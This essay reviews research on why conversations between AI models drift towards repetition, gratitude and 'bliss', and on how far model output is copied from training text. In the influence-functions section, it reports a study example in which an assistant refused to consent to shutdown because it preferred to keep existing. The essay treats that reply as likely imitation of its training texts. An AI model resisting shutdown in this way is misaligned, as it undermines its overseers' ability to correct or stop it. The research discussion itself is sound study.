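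If each model has its own destination, its debates should end close to one another and far from where other models' debates end. Ko and Geiping measured this with a "basin separation score", which divides the distance between a model's endings and the nearest other model's endings by the spread of the model's own endings, using squared distances for both. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Because every score exceeds one, they conclude that the models' endings are separate.

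Unfortunately, the score would exceed one whatever the models did. Let W(A) be the average squared distance from model A's endings to their own centre, W(B) the same for model B, and D the distance between the two centres. The average squared distance between an ending of A and an ending of B is then always

W(A) + W(B) + D²

Dividing by W(A) gives the score:

score = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

The score can't fall below 1 because neither W(B) nor D² can be negative. It equals 1 only if all of B's endings are exactly at A's centre, and two models with identical sets of endings would score 2. We therefore can't conclude anything from all eight models passing the threshold.

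Four of the eight models scored below 2: Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Gemini Flash's debate endings were closer to the centre of each of these models' clusters than the model's own endings were. The endings might still be distinguishable, because a small cluster can lie inside a large one, but the word "separation" suggests clusters that don't overlap.

Other measurements in the same study support a weaker version of the claim. A silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the endings by model scored 0.066, which is low, but random labels almost never score as high. Grouping them by subject scored −0.032, though the comparison was biased against grouping by subject because the researchers had already subtracted each subject's average.

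Two checks made the result more convincing. Ko and Geiping first removed the supporting and opposing roles and called both speakers "discussants". The models still started from the same region and moved apart in their own directions, so the assigned roles can't be what separates them. Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the debates three times with different random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar regions. This suggests that chance in the choice of tokens affects how a debate develops more than where it ends.

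"Attractor" may still be too strong a word for what most of these models have. An attractor should make conversations with different starting points converge. The spread between debates on different subjects shrank from the first turn to the last for Gemini Flash (by 40%), GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, where it more than doubled. Those five seem to have a characteristic manner, but where their conversations end up depends on the subject.

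The printed excerpts seem to show some of these manners. Nemotron turned a debate about violent video games into heavily emphasized slogans, then repeated them word for word. GPT-4.1 nano, discussing phones in schools, settled into one bland sentence about involving students and kept paraphrasing it.

### What happens when the two models differ?

William and Laura may have run on the same model or on two different ones. If the models were different, each could have pulled the other away from its usual course.

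In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku interrupted a run of agreement to ask whether the two speakers had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and then began commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku habitually does. When Gemini Flash Lite debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the two ended up thanking each other instead.

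Ko and Geiping measured the effect in two ways. They first asked how close together two different models end up. For each subject they compared the distance between the two models' final messages in a shared debate with the distance between the endings of their separate self-play debates. On average the shared debate reduced the distance by 23.6%. The reduction was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, two models from the same company, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. (The average is over 17 pairings, in which Grok and Qwen appear together twice.)

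A reduction of 23.6% is modest, since some convergence was almost inevitable. Two messages from the same conversation usually have more in common than two from separate conversations, whoever wrote them, because they are about the same thing at the same moment. The models therefore kept most of what distinguishes them.

The second measurement shows which model moved. It uses a line from where model A's self-play debate ended to where model B's ended. The "pull" on A is how far along this line A's final message falls when A debates B. A pull of 0 means that A ended level with its own self-play ending, and a pull of 1 means that it reached B's.

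Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. On this measure, Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners and nano about two thirds. But nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its figure may reflect that pairing as much as nano itself.

The measure also overstates how easily some models move. If nano's self-play debate about zoos happened to end somewhere odd, a second debate would probably end somewhere more ordinary, and so closer to where other models end, even if the partner had no influence. This effect is largest for models whose endings vary a lot, and nano's vary more than most. Haiku's endings also vary a fair amount, yet its pull was the lowest of all, so the finding that Haiku resists its partner is more believable than the finding that nano moves easily.

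A pair of models might also go somewhere that neither goes alone, which is the most interesting possibility for spontaneity. In the geometry, this would appear as movement to the side of the line between the two self-play endings. Sideways movement averaged 0.82 of the line's length, but most of it was ordinary variation. When Ko and Geiping substituted a model's self-play endings from other subjects, with no partner involved, they still got 0.75, so the partner's effect was real but small.

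### What would count as leaving the usual course?

Anthropic also tested how Claude responds when a user sends only the word "hi", over and over. In one-off trials, Claude Sonnet 3.5 said it would stop responding and then sent "[No response]", Opus 3 treated the greetings as a meditative ritual, Opus 4 gave a fun fact for each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

Anthropic repeated the test many times with Mythos Preview and found each conversation creative and unique. Often the model told a long serial story with a growing cast. In one, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Nobody could have predicted that villain, but someone who had read a few of the other transcripts might well have expected a serial with animals in it.

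Conversations between models vary in much the same way. The exact wording differs from run to run, but the kind of ending is largely predictable if one knows the model and how the conversation began. Someone who always guessed the most common ending Anthropic found for each model would be right 66% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, 57% for Opus 4.6 and 55% for Mythos Preview. Those rates are high given that there are several possible endings, but many conversations still end in some other way. Most of these probably aren't departures from learned patterns, since a model can have several habitual endings.

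Repetition is more common than bliss in these experiments. By the late turns of the debates, word overlap between consecutive messages (where 1 means identical) had reached 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. A model that still writes new sentences after 20 turns has therefore avoided the repetition that many others fall into.

The debates also became friendlier, even though the speakers had started with instructions to believe opposite things. A language model scored how far each message agreed with the one before, from −1 for rejection to 1 for endorsement. The average across all the debates rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 at the end, while the share of each message devoted to rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. Ko and Geiping show fairly clearly that most post-trained models drift this way, though why they do is a separate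 question.

None of these studies set love as the topic. The closest measurement comes from Ko and Geiping, who ran an emotion classifier on the debates that divided each message among 28 labels. For Qwen 3.5, the share for gratitude rose from 0.4% in the early turns to 8.2% in the late ones, while the share for love rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. This suggests that two models left to discuss a public policy are much more likely to thank each other than to declare their love. Nobody has measured in this way what models usually do on a date.

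If William and Laura behaved like the debaters, they would have argued early and agreed later. A quarrel over monogamy would then be ordinary in the first few turns but unusual after a long stretch of agreement. By the last turns, GPT-4o mini's agreement score had reached 0.85 and Grok 4.1's only 0.36, so a late quarrel would be more unusual for GPT-4o mini. Without knowing which models played the two characters, viewers can't tell which score to compare them with.

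## Why do these conversations drift towards warmth and love?

The best-known explanation starts with an example of repeated image copying. If someone asks ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce the result, and so on for hundreds of rounds, the people in it tend to turn into grotesque caricatures of black people. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that ChatGPT has a slight bias towards adding diversity. Its effect is too small to notice in one picture but accumulates with each copy.

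Alexander argues that two copies of Claude form the same kind of loop, because each builds on what the other says. He presumes that Anthropic pushed Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the character who best fits this description is "kind of a hippie". Claude still stays on topic when someone asks about flatworm genetics, but when two copies talk for long enough, even a tiny bias toward this character can take over the conversation.

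If he is right, models with different biases should drift to different extremes, and they seem to. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that opened with lines such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." In one, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted a "Growth Contract" and had reached version 3.1 when one of them wrote that it had no job for the contract to cover. This fits the feedback account, but only loosely, because one can always name a bias after seeing where a conversation ended. A stricter test would measure a model's bias in single replies and use it to predict where the conversation will end.

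### The feedback loop as arithmetic

Suppose that one could score the warmth of a message from 0 to 1, and that each reply depended only on the message before it:

warmth next turn = 0.05 + 0.9 × warmth now

The numbers in this example are invented. The 0.05 is the slight bias, which is how warmly the model answers a neutral message. The 0.9 is the share of its partner's warmth that it returns.

Warmth stops changing when the next value equals the current one, so w = 0.05 + 0.9w, which gives w = 0.5. The loop has made the bias ten times as strong. After t turns, warmth is 0.5 + 0.9^t × (starting warmth − 0.5), so the conversation approaches 0.5 from either side:

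| | Cold start (0) | Effusive start (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 turns | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| After 30 turns | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The effusive conversation cools down. This kind of feedback pulls conversations towards a certain level of warmth, and it looks like escalation only because most conversations start well below that level.

The level is very sensitive to the multiplier. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the resting point from 0.5 to 1, the top of the scale, while lowering it to 0.8 moves it to 0.25. Two versions of Claude could therefore be equally warm to strangers and still settle at different levels, because one returns slightly more of the warmth it receives. If the partner sends only neutral messages, warmth stays at 0.05, which is roughly why the person with the flatworms never sees Claude drift towards warmth and love.

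With a multiplier above one, such as 1.1, the equation has no resting point on the scale. A conversation that starts at 0 passes 1 on turn 12, and one that starts at 0.9 passes it on the next turn, so something outside the equation has to stop the growth. Perhaps the models run out of stronger words. If the bias is slightly cold instead, at −0.05, the balance point is at 0.5 again, but conversations move away from it. One that starts at 0.6 reaches the top of the scale in 17 turns, and one that starts at 0.4 reaches the bottom in the same time.

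DeepSeek's conversations look more like this last case. They reached bliss when they opened with "Hello!" but not when they opened with an arithmetic problem. With a multiplier of 0.9, they would eventually end up in the same place whatever the opening.

### Do models pick up each other's habits?

The loop works only if models return some of what they receive. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found that models do this with grammar. They gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different styles of speaking and paired each copy with every other to discuss "What makes a day a good day?" Of the 136 conversations, they discarded 12 that became repetitive.

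They then checked whether the grammatical structures in the last 49% of a conversation had already appeared in the partner's turns in the first 49%. For comparison, they looked for the same structures in the speech of someone from an unrelated conversation. Counting only the partner's structures ruled out each model just repeating itself. Their regression implies that the odds of finding a structure of average frequency in the earlier speech were about 22% higher when the speaker was the actual partner. The same analysis of 650 telephone conversations between people gave about 26%.

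Nobody had told the models to adapt. In another 506 conversations between one pair of speakers, the two styles kept moving closer, fastest at the beginning. Kandra and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-4o conditions each reply on the exact wording of the entire conversation. They tested only one model on one topic, and they measured sentence structure, not warmth, but their result makes something like the 0.9 in the equation plausible. It doesn't explain the 0.05, because two speakers who copy each other could just as well become equally rude.

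### What two Anthropic researchers made of it

In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview, the magazine Asterisk spoke to Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, and Kyle Fish, who works there on model welfare. Both accept part of Alexander's explanation. Bowman said it "feels about right". He said models learn during fine-tuning to take conversations in a warmer and more curious direction, and if that builds on itself 50 times, the result is mantras and spiral emojis.

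Bowman had also tried to steer Claude away from bliss with prompts that imitated the "infinite backrooms", online conversations between copies of Claude that were full of prophecies of doom. Claude produced almost no such prophecies and kept returning to bliss instead.

Fish was surprised that two models nearly always went to the same extreme, given how many other tendencies Claude has, though not that they went to an extreme at all. He could only suggest that the tendency behind it is slightly stronger than the rest. The toy equation makes his suggestion more plausible, since a small advantage in the multiplier produces a large one in the outcome.

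The interviewer Clara Collier raised a better objection. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just said, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it winds down into near silence. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails at more than one point in the conversation. The copies discuss consciousness early on, so amplifying this would produce ever deeper philosophy, but the talk becomes speculative, then manic, then calm and almost empty.

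The equation has the same defect, because it has no phases. It could be fixed by giving philosophy, gratitude and calm an equation each, with different biases and multipliers, so that one overtakes another. But enough equations could reproduce any sequence already observed, so a good fit would prove little.

Another possibility is that the loop amplifies something other than warmth. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* lists four candidates: simplicity, talk about the conversation itself, confidence, and how hard a statement is to contradict. "Everything is one" is hard to contradict and leaves a partner with little to add, so the conversation would naturally end in silence. This is probably the best available answer to Collier, at least for Claude. It fits GPT-5.2 less well, because that model's contracts gained new clauses, which suggests there was still more to add.

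### Training for a warm, agreeable character

Post-training is the obvious source of the slight bias. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), researchers have traced sycophancy, the habit of matching the other party's views and preferences, partly to human raters who favour agreeable answers during training. A user can curb this habit by disagreeing or changing the subject, which a second model with the same habit probably won't do.

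If training is the cause, the drift should change as training proceeds. The post on funny attractor states tested this with OLMo, an open model whose developers release checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. After early training on example replies, two instances of the model exchanged identical empty courtesies, in one case adding postscripts past P.P.P.P.P.S. to say they were still available. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, they produced programming tutorials and a fantasy story about healing grass. Early in reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four out of five conversations consisted of leaf emojis and lines such as "Just being. Together."

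Post-training clearly affects where these conversations go. However, five conversations per stage is very few, and the post concludes that OLMo has no consistent attractor. Probably no one rewarded OLMo for leaf emojis, so the effect must have been indirect.

One result counts against the idea that post-training simply makes models optimistic. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Before post-training, its answers were close to people's. Afterwards, it rated the world as markedly less good, less safe and less alive. When six other models answered the questionnaire after a long conversation with a copy of themselves, their scores rose on all four scales. The more positive view therefore seems to come from the conversation and not directly from training. Post-training may still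 contribute indirectly, because a model with a negative view of the world can write warmly, and its partner responds to that warmth.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the bliss attractor reflects "the dynamics of dialogue itself", not a particular model or prompt. That conclusion is too strong, since some of the models they tested mostly did not enter it.

### Two assistants with nothing to do

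An assistant's habits suit conversations with someone who needs help. *SPASM* (2026), a study of simulated conversations between models, points out that post-training rewards cooperation, suggestions and explanations, but seldom teaches a model to be a user who asks for things and pushes back. When two assistants talk, neither brings a problem to work on, so they are left to talk about the conversation, each other and themselves, and an agreeable speaker will probably compliment all three.

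This got awkward when two copies of GPT-5.2 were asked to talk about climbing. One asked what kind of climbing the other did, so that it could tailor its advice. The other said that it didn't climb but would happily help, and asked a similar question in return. They ended up repeating "Grades are local" to each other.

A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* wondered what people would do if they had to talk forever by radio from sensory deprivation tanks. Another replied that people would keep changing the subject because they get hungry, cold and sleepy. Language models don't have physical needs that interrupt their conversations.

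If these conversations drift because the models have no task, giving them one should prevent it, and the arithmetic problem did so for DeepSeek. Supplying a user should also help, but it made little difference in the same post's experiments. Grok, playing a bored office worker, asked another copy of itself about spreadsheets, and several turns later both were writing in capitals about fantasy football and video games. When Claude played the user, the two copies exchanged hearts and said goodbye until "the laptop closes". These results aren't decisive, because the user was still a model trained as an assistant.

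Tasks don't prevent all kinds of drift either. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations in which models had assigned roles in transactions or advice. In up to 70% of them, depending on the model and the domain, a model abandoned its role and began to mirror its partner. This happened in conversations of seven or more turns. Even with advanced reasoning models, it affected 32.8% of conversations. Making the models reply in a structured format reduced the rate to 9%. Mirroring is different from affection, but it is the mechanism on which the feedback account depends, and it occurred here even though the models had tasks.

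### Goodbyes that cannot end

Bowman described a typical path in which the models discuss some subject, reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and go on from there into bliss. The gratitude makes sense because people thank each other at the end of phone calls, letters and meetings, though Bowman didn't offer this explanation. Once a subject is exhausted, thanks are a likely continuation, and the likely reply to thanks is more thanks. People would end the conversation at that point, but in these experiments the software prompts the models for another message.

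Two copies of OLMo spent their turns wishing each other peaceful tides and guiding stars in slightly different words each time, though any of these messages could have ended the conversation.

This explanation predicts that models will stop early if they can. Fish said that when he let them end the conversation at any time, they usually did so before reaching deep bliss. He thought one of several possible reasons was that the models may not want to go there and do so only because the conversation continues. On the feedback account, they don't reach deep bliss because a short conversation leaves less time for warmth to build. In the toy equation, warmth reaches only 0.20 after five turns from a cold start.

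The early exits are more of a problem for those who think that models drift into bliss because they prefer it. They argue that when no user is steering, where the conversation ends up must show what the model likes. If so, it is odd that models leave before they get there. A commenter on the attractor post compared the drift to a person who eats every crisp in the bowl although he is already full, since each small step can be tempting without the result being something he wants. The bliss post makes a similar objection. Claude's choices elsewhere suggest that it would rather do something like write a guide to building a cheap water filter, so anyone who explains the drift by preference has to explain why its conversations don't end up there.

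Imitation of human farewells explains the gratitude and goodbyes, but not the talk of cosmic unity. Fish also saw his conversations turn to consciousness almost immediately, long before there was any reason for a farewell.

### Drifting away from the assistant

Perhaps the helpful assistant is a character that the model gradually stops playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. They then subtracted the average activations for all the roles from the average for the model's normal manner, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie in this direction, the more the model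 is behaving like its usual self.

They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of subject, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mostly on what it has just read. A model that has drifted can therefore return quickly. For example, an instruction to play an insider-trading broker pushed Qwen away from the assistant end, and some ordinary how-to questions brought it back. Two copies of Claude discussing their own consciousness never ask each other such questions,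 so nothing brings them back.

The Assistant Axis may also explain why these conversations turn mystical. When the researchers artificially pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, both produced mystical, poetic prose. Qwen more often invented a human life for itself, including a birthplace. The link between the axis and spiritual language seems to predate post-training, because pushing base models towards the assistant end made them less likely to describe their purpose in spiritual terms.

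Love and gratitude may have different causes. "Generous" and "supportive" were among the traits closest to Llama's normal manner, while "romantic" was among those furthest from Gemma's. The comparison is tentative because these are different models. Still, a model could repeatedly thank its partner while staying in its assistant character, but it would probably have to leave that character to declare love.

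Lu and colleagues didn't study Claude or conversations between two assistants. Their simulated users sometimes pressed the model hard, for example by telling it that it was "still hedging". The axis also shows where a model is but not what moved it there.

The attractor post goes further and suggests that models revert to base-model behaviour once a conversation becomes strange enough. That would explain the repetition, but it doesn't explain the bliss very well, since OLMo became more serene late in its training, and the base models that Maiti and colleagues connected ended up listing local shops.

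### Telling the causes apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. Training could supply a slight warmth, mutual copying could amplify it, the absence of a task could leave it unchecked, and a rule against leaving could give it 30 turns to grow. Movement along the Assistant Axis could be what all this looks like from inside the model. They differ over which part one would have to remove to stop the drift, and one can test that by changing one thing at a time, with the same model and the same opening:

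| Change | Cause that it would remove |
|---|---|
| Edit the warmth out of every message before passing it on | Feedback |
| Use a copy from an earlier stage of post-training | Training for warmth |
| Supply a new practical problem every few turns | Lack of a task |
| Let either copy end the conversation | Farewells that cannot end |
| Hold the model near the assistant end of the axis | Drift from the assistant |

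Editing the messages would be the most informative change, because if feedback causes the drift, warmth should then stay near its starting bias however long the conversation lasts. If the copies still became grateful once they had exhausted a subject, imitation of farewells would be the better explanation. The editing would have to include each model's own earlier messages, since it reads those too.

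Giving the models practical problems is a less clean test, because such problems also push a model towards the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues' activation capping avoids this. Whenever the model falls below a set point on the axis, the software moves it back to that point, and otherwise leaves it alone. They used it to cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. If two capped copies with no task kept thanking each other for 30 turns but never mentioned eternity or love, the gratitude would belong to the assistant character, and the talk of eternity and love would come from leaving it.

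## Is a model's talk of love copied from its training text?

Whatever makes two models drift towards love, the words they use may be copied, which is pattern completion in the narrow sense.

Copying is a matter of degree. Suppose that a novel in the training text contains the sentence "I loved you before I could spell your name." That sentence and all the lines below are invented:

| Kind of borrowing | The model's line | What a search for exact matches would find |
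|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | I loved you before I could spell your name. | The novel |
| Close paraphrase | I was in love with you before I even knew how to spell your name. | Scraps such as "how to spell your name", mostly in unrelated documents |
| Recombined stock phrases | You are my rock, my other half and the light of my life. | Each phrase separately, in a great many documents |
| New sentence in a familiar genre | I would wait for you at every bus stop in Leicester. | Ordinary fragments such as "wait for you at" |

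A teacher would call the first two plagiarism, although a search for exact matches would catch only the first. The third is unoriginal because the model took its phrases from common usage rather than from one author. The bus-stop line may be entirely new, but love songs often include extravagant promises to wait.

### Counting new word sequences

The simplest measure of novelty is the number of n-word sequences in a model's output that never occur in the training text. McCoy and colleagues applied it to language models in 2021.

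The result depends heavily on n. All ten two-word runs in the 11-word bus-stop line probably occur somewhere in a large training text, but the full line probably doesn't. The same line can therefore score 0% for novelty when n is 2 and 100% when n is 11, so a score means little without its n.

A high score is also easy to get. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 different five-word runs, and a training text of 4.6 trillion words could contain at most about one in 20 million of them. Most of those runs are gibberish, so words drawn at random would score higher than any poet's work. It would be fairer to compare the model's text with love letters that people wrote after the developers had collected the training text, because those also contain many new runs.

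Small edits can make a copy look original. If the model changes "spell" to "pronounce" in the novel's nine-word sentence, three of the five runs of five words become new, so the sentence scores 60% for novelty.

### Tracing a reply back to documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that also shows where the matching words occur. It works on the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training text. For one of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that text amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in three main steps:

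1. It finds every stretch of the reply that occurs word for word in the training text and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the reply. These tend to be long or to contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how relevant they are to the whole exchange.

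The search is fast because an index sorts positions in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows them, so the software can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The search took about 4.5 seconds per reply, for replies averaging 458 tokens.

In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool also found in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there, but it is plain enough that the model could have produced it without that source. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. The second step also keeps some stretches of text from every reply, about 23 for one of average length, so a love letter with many highlighted phrases isn't necessarily less original than other text.

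*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same tool to OLMo's reasoning about moral questions and found little verbatim overlap with its training text in any language tested. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The share in the decision may be small partly because a decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning before it. Still, the low overall overlap counts against the idea that the model was reciting. Talk of love could overlap more, because there are more famous lines about love than about moral reasoning.

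Exact matching also misses disguised copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that occurred in many documents. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly it ranked the true source. A love letter with the names and city changed would presumably be hard to trace for the same reason.

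Outsiders can't run these tests on most commercial models, because the developers don't release the training text. A web search is a poor substitute. Even if it found William's line on a website, his model may not have trained on that page, and if it found nothing, the line could still be in the training text.

### Which texts made the reply likelier?

A text can influence a reply without sharing any distinctive words with it. Influence functions try to measure this by estimating how the model's output would change if its developers added one more copy of a given text to the training set. Retraining the model for each text would cost far too much, so researchers calculate an approximation from the finished model:

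influence of text z on reply f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's error in predicting text z, and −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z would push the weights. H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the weights move, so multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces movement in directions that would sharply raise that error. The function f is the logarithm of the reply's probability, and ∇f describes how f changes with the weights.

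If a model had only one weight, with ∇f = 2, H = 4 and ∇L(z) = −3, the influence would be −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. With 1,000 texts in the training set, one more copy of z would raise the reply's log-probability by about 1.5/1,000, making the reply about 0.15% more likely. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H as well.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In one example, a person told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning and would prefer to continue, a reply that a reader might well call spontaneous.

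For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training texts had little to do with the subject of the reply but shared short word sequences with it. One, an article about an Israeli coalition government, shared the phrase "continue existing". Another was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution.

For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential texts were much more clearly related to the reply. The top one was a science-fiction passage in which a ship's computer named Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. Both shared the reply's theme of wanting to go on living but few of its words. A search for exact matches would therefore have missed the Hal passage, though it would have found the text about the coalition government.

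Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating such passages, not planning to save itself. They acknowledge that their method can't rule out planning, because a model might learn to plan from many texts, none of which would score highly. They prefer imitation as the simpler explanation. Their preference is reasonable, but their method is biased towards imitation, because ranking individual texts is much better at finding a text the model could have imitated than at finding the sources of a general skill.

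They also found that influence is usually spread over many texts, so typical replies don't seem to come from memorising a handful of passages. A text had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the reply. A story that introduces a robot and then has it declare its love should therefore make a robot's declaration of love more likely, but a story that reveals the speaker is a robot only after the declaration should have almost no effect.

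If talk of love works like the shutdown example, the training texts that influenced William and Laura's quarrel might include reviews of *Her* that share hardly a sentence with it. The quarrel would then be derivative but not copied. However, Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training text. They also calculated influence for pretrained models, although the shutdown reply came from an assistant that had been trained further. This difference matters for talk of love because post-training has a large effect on how warm conversations between models become.

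Later research gives reasons to doubt the scores themselves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimated influence of texts corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing those texts or giving them more weight in training.

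A high score can also be misleading about why a text matters. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations did not explicitly check whether high-scoring texts had the property under study. A text might instead share another feature with the reply, one that tends to accompany that property. For example, a love letter could score highly for William's declaration because both address someone as "you" in short sentences. A landlord's letter with those same features might then score nearly as high.

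Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, present a newer method for tracing a model's reply to its training texts. They adjust the model slightly, in one direction to make the reply more likely and in the other to make it less likely, then measure which training texts become easier or harder for the model to predict. They report better results than earlier methods and say that theirs can trace style as well as facts. Tracing style would help with declarations of love, which often owe more to a style than to a particular source.

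Researchers should probably use more than one method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. The Hal result is easier to trust than most because readers can see the shared theme, but it is only a clue about the cause. Retraining the model without stories about pleading machines would be a much stronger test.

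### Why do different models give similar answers?

William and Laura agreed that intimacy meant sharing thoughts and experiences. They might have given the same definition if they had never met, though viewers may have taken their agreement as a sign of mutual understanding.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' separate answers are. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. The temperature was 1.0, which left plenty of room for the answers to vary by chance. To measure similarity, they compared lists of numbers representing the answers, as Ko and Geiping did with their debates, with 1 meaning identical.

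When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models replied, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause. Possible causes include overlapping training data and some models training on text that other models wrote.

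Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, is far too low a baseline for judging these figures. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, whoever writes them. Using answers from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

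Some of the effect remains in the harder comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. But neither study has a usable human baseline. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, so people might choose it very often too.

Love was one of the subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write metaphors about it, 50 times each, and had another model sort samples of 100 answers by their main idea:

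| Subject | Share of answers with the commonest idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 68% | 1.6 |
| Love | 41% | 3.3 |
| Nature | 23% | 4.9 |

An effective number of 3.3 means that the answers were about as varied as if the models had chosen equally often among 3.3 ideas. The models' answers about love were therefore less stereotyped than their answers about time, but their variety was still limited. Two randomly chosen answers about love would both express the most common idea about 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41), and some other pairs would share a less common idea.

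So two models can agree about love at least one time in six without communicating, like two students who give the same answer because they used the same textbook. They should agree more often in conversation, since models tend to converge as they talk. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they have reached a shared understanding. The evidence would be stronger if the models gave different answers when asked separately, and one then changed its answer because of an objection the other raised.

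A prompt can also make a model seem more original. Across 12 subjects, telling the models that they were a poet known for startling imagery cut the most common idea's share of answers from 39% to 18%. Part of that drop came from more answers fitting no common idea, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. If William's system prompt called him a poet, an unusual image from him would be less surprising.

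### New sentences from old material

Suppose, in another invented example, that William told Laura, "Before you, my memory was a warehouse. Now it is a harbour, and every ship carries your name." A search of the training text for exact matches might find none longer than a few words. But the idea that love gives meaning to an empty life is very old, a harbour is a stock image of safety, and many love songs contrast life before and after meeting someone. The main novelty is that William talks about his memory where a human lover would talk about his heart, and that follows almost automatically from making the lover an AI.

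The wording of the speech would be original, but most of its ideas would be borrowed. A test of word sequences can only detect original wording. To test whether the ideas are original too, researchers would have to compare the themes and images in the model's output with those in its training text.

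## Is the model playing a part, or does something inside it drive what it says?

Suppose William defends monogamy against Laura. His arguments may be centuries old, but something in the model's calculations still has to produce them at that moment. People disagree about whether it is more like a table of word frequencies, an actor's grasp of a part, or a will.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that a model strings together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. On this view, William says "I only want you" because such words tend to follow words like Laura's.

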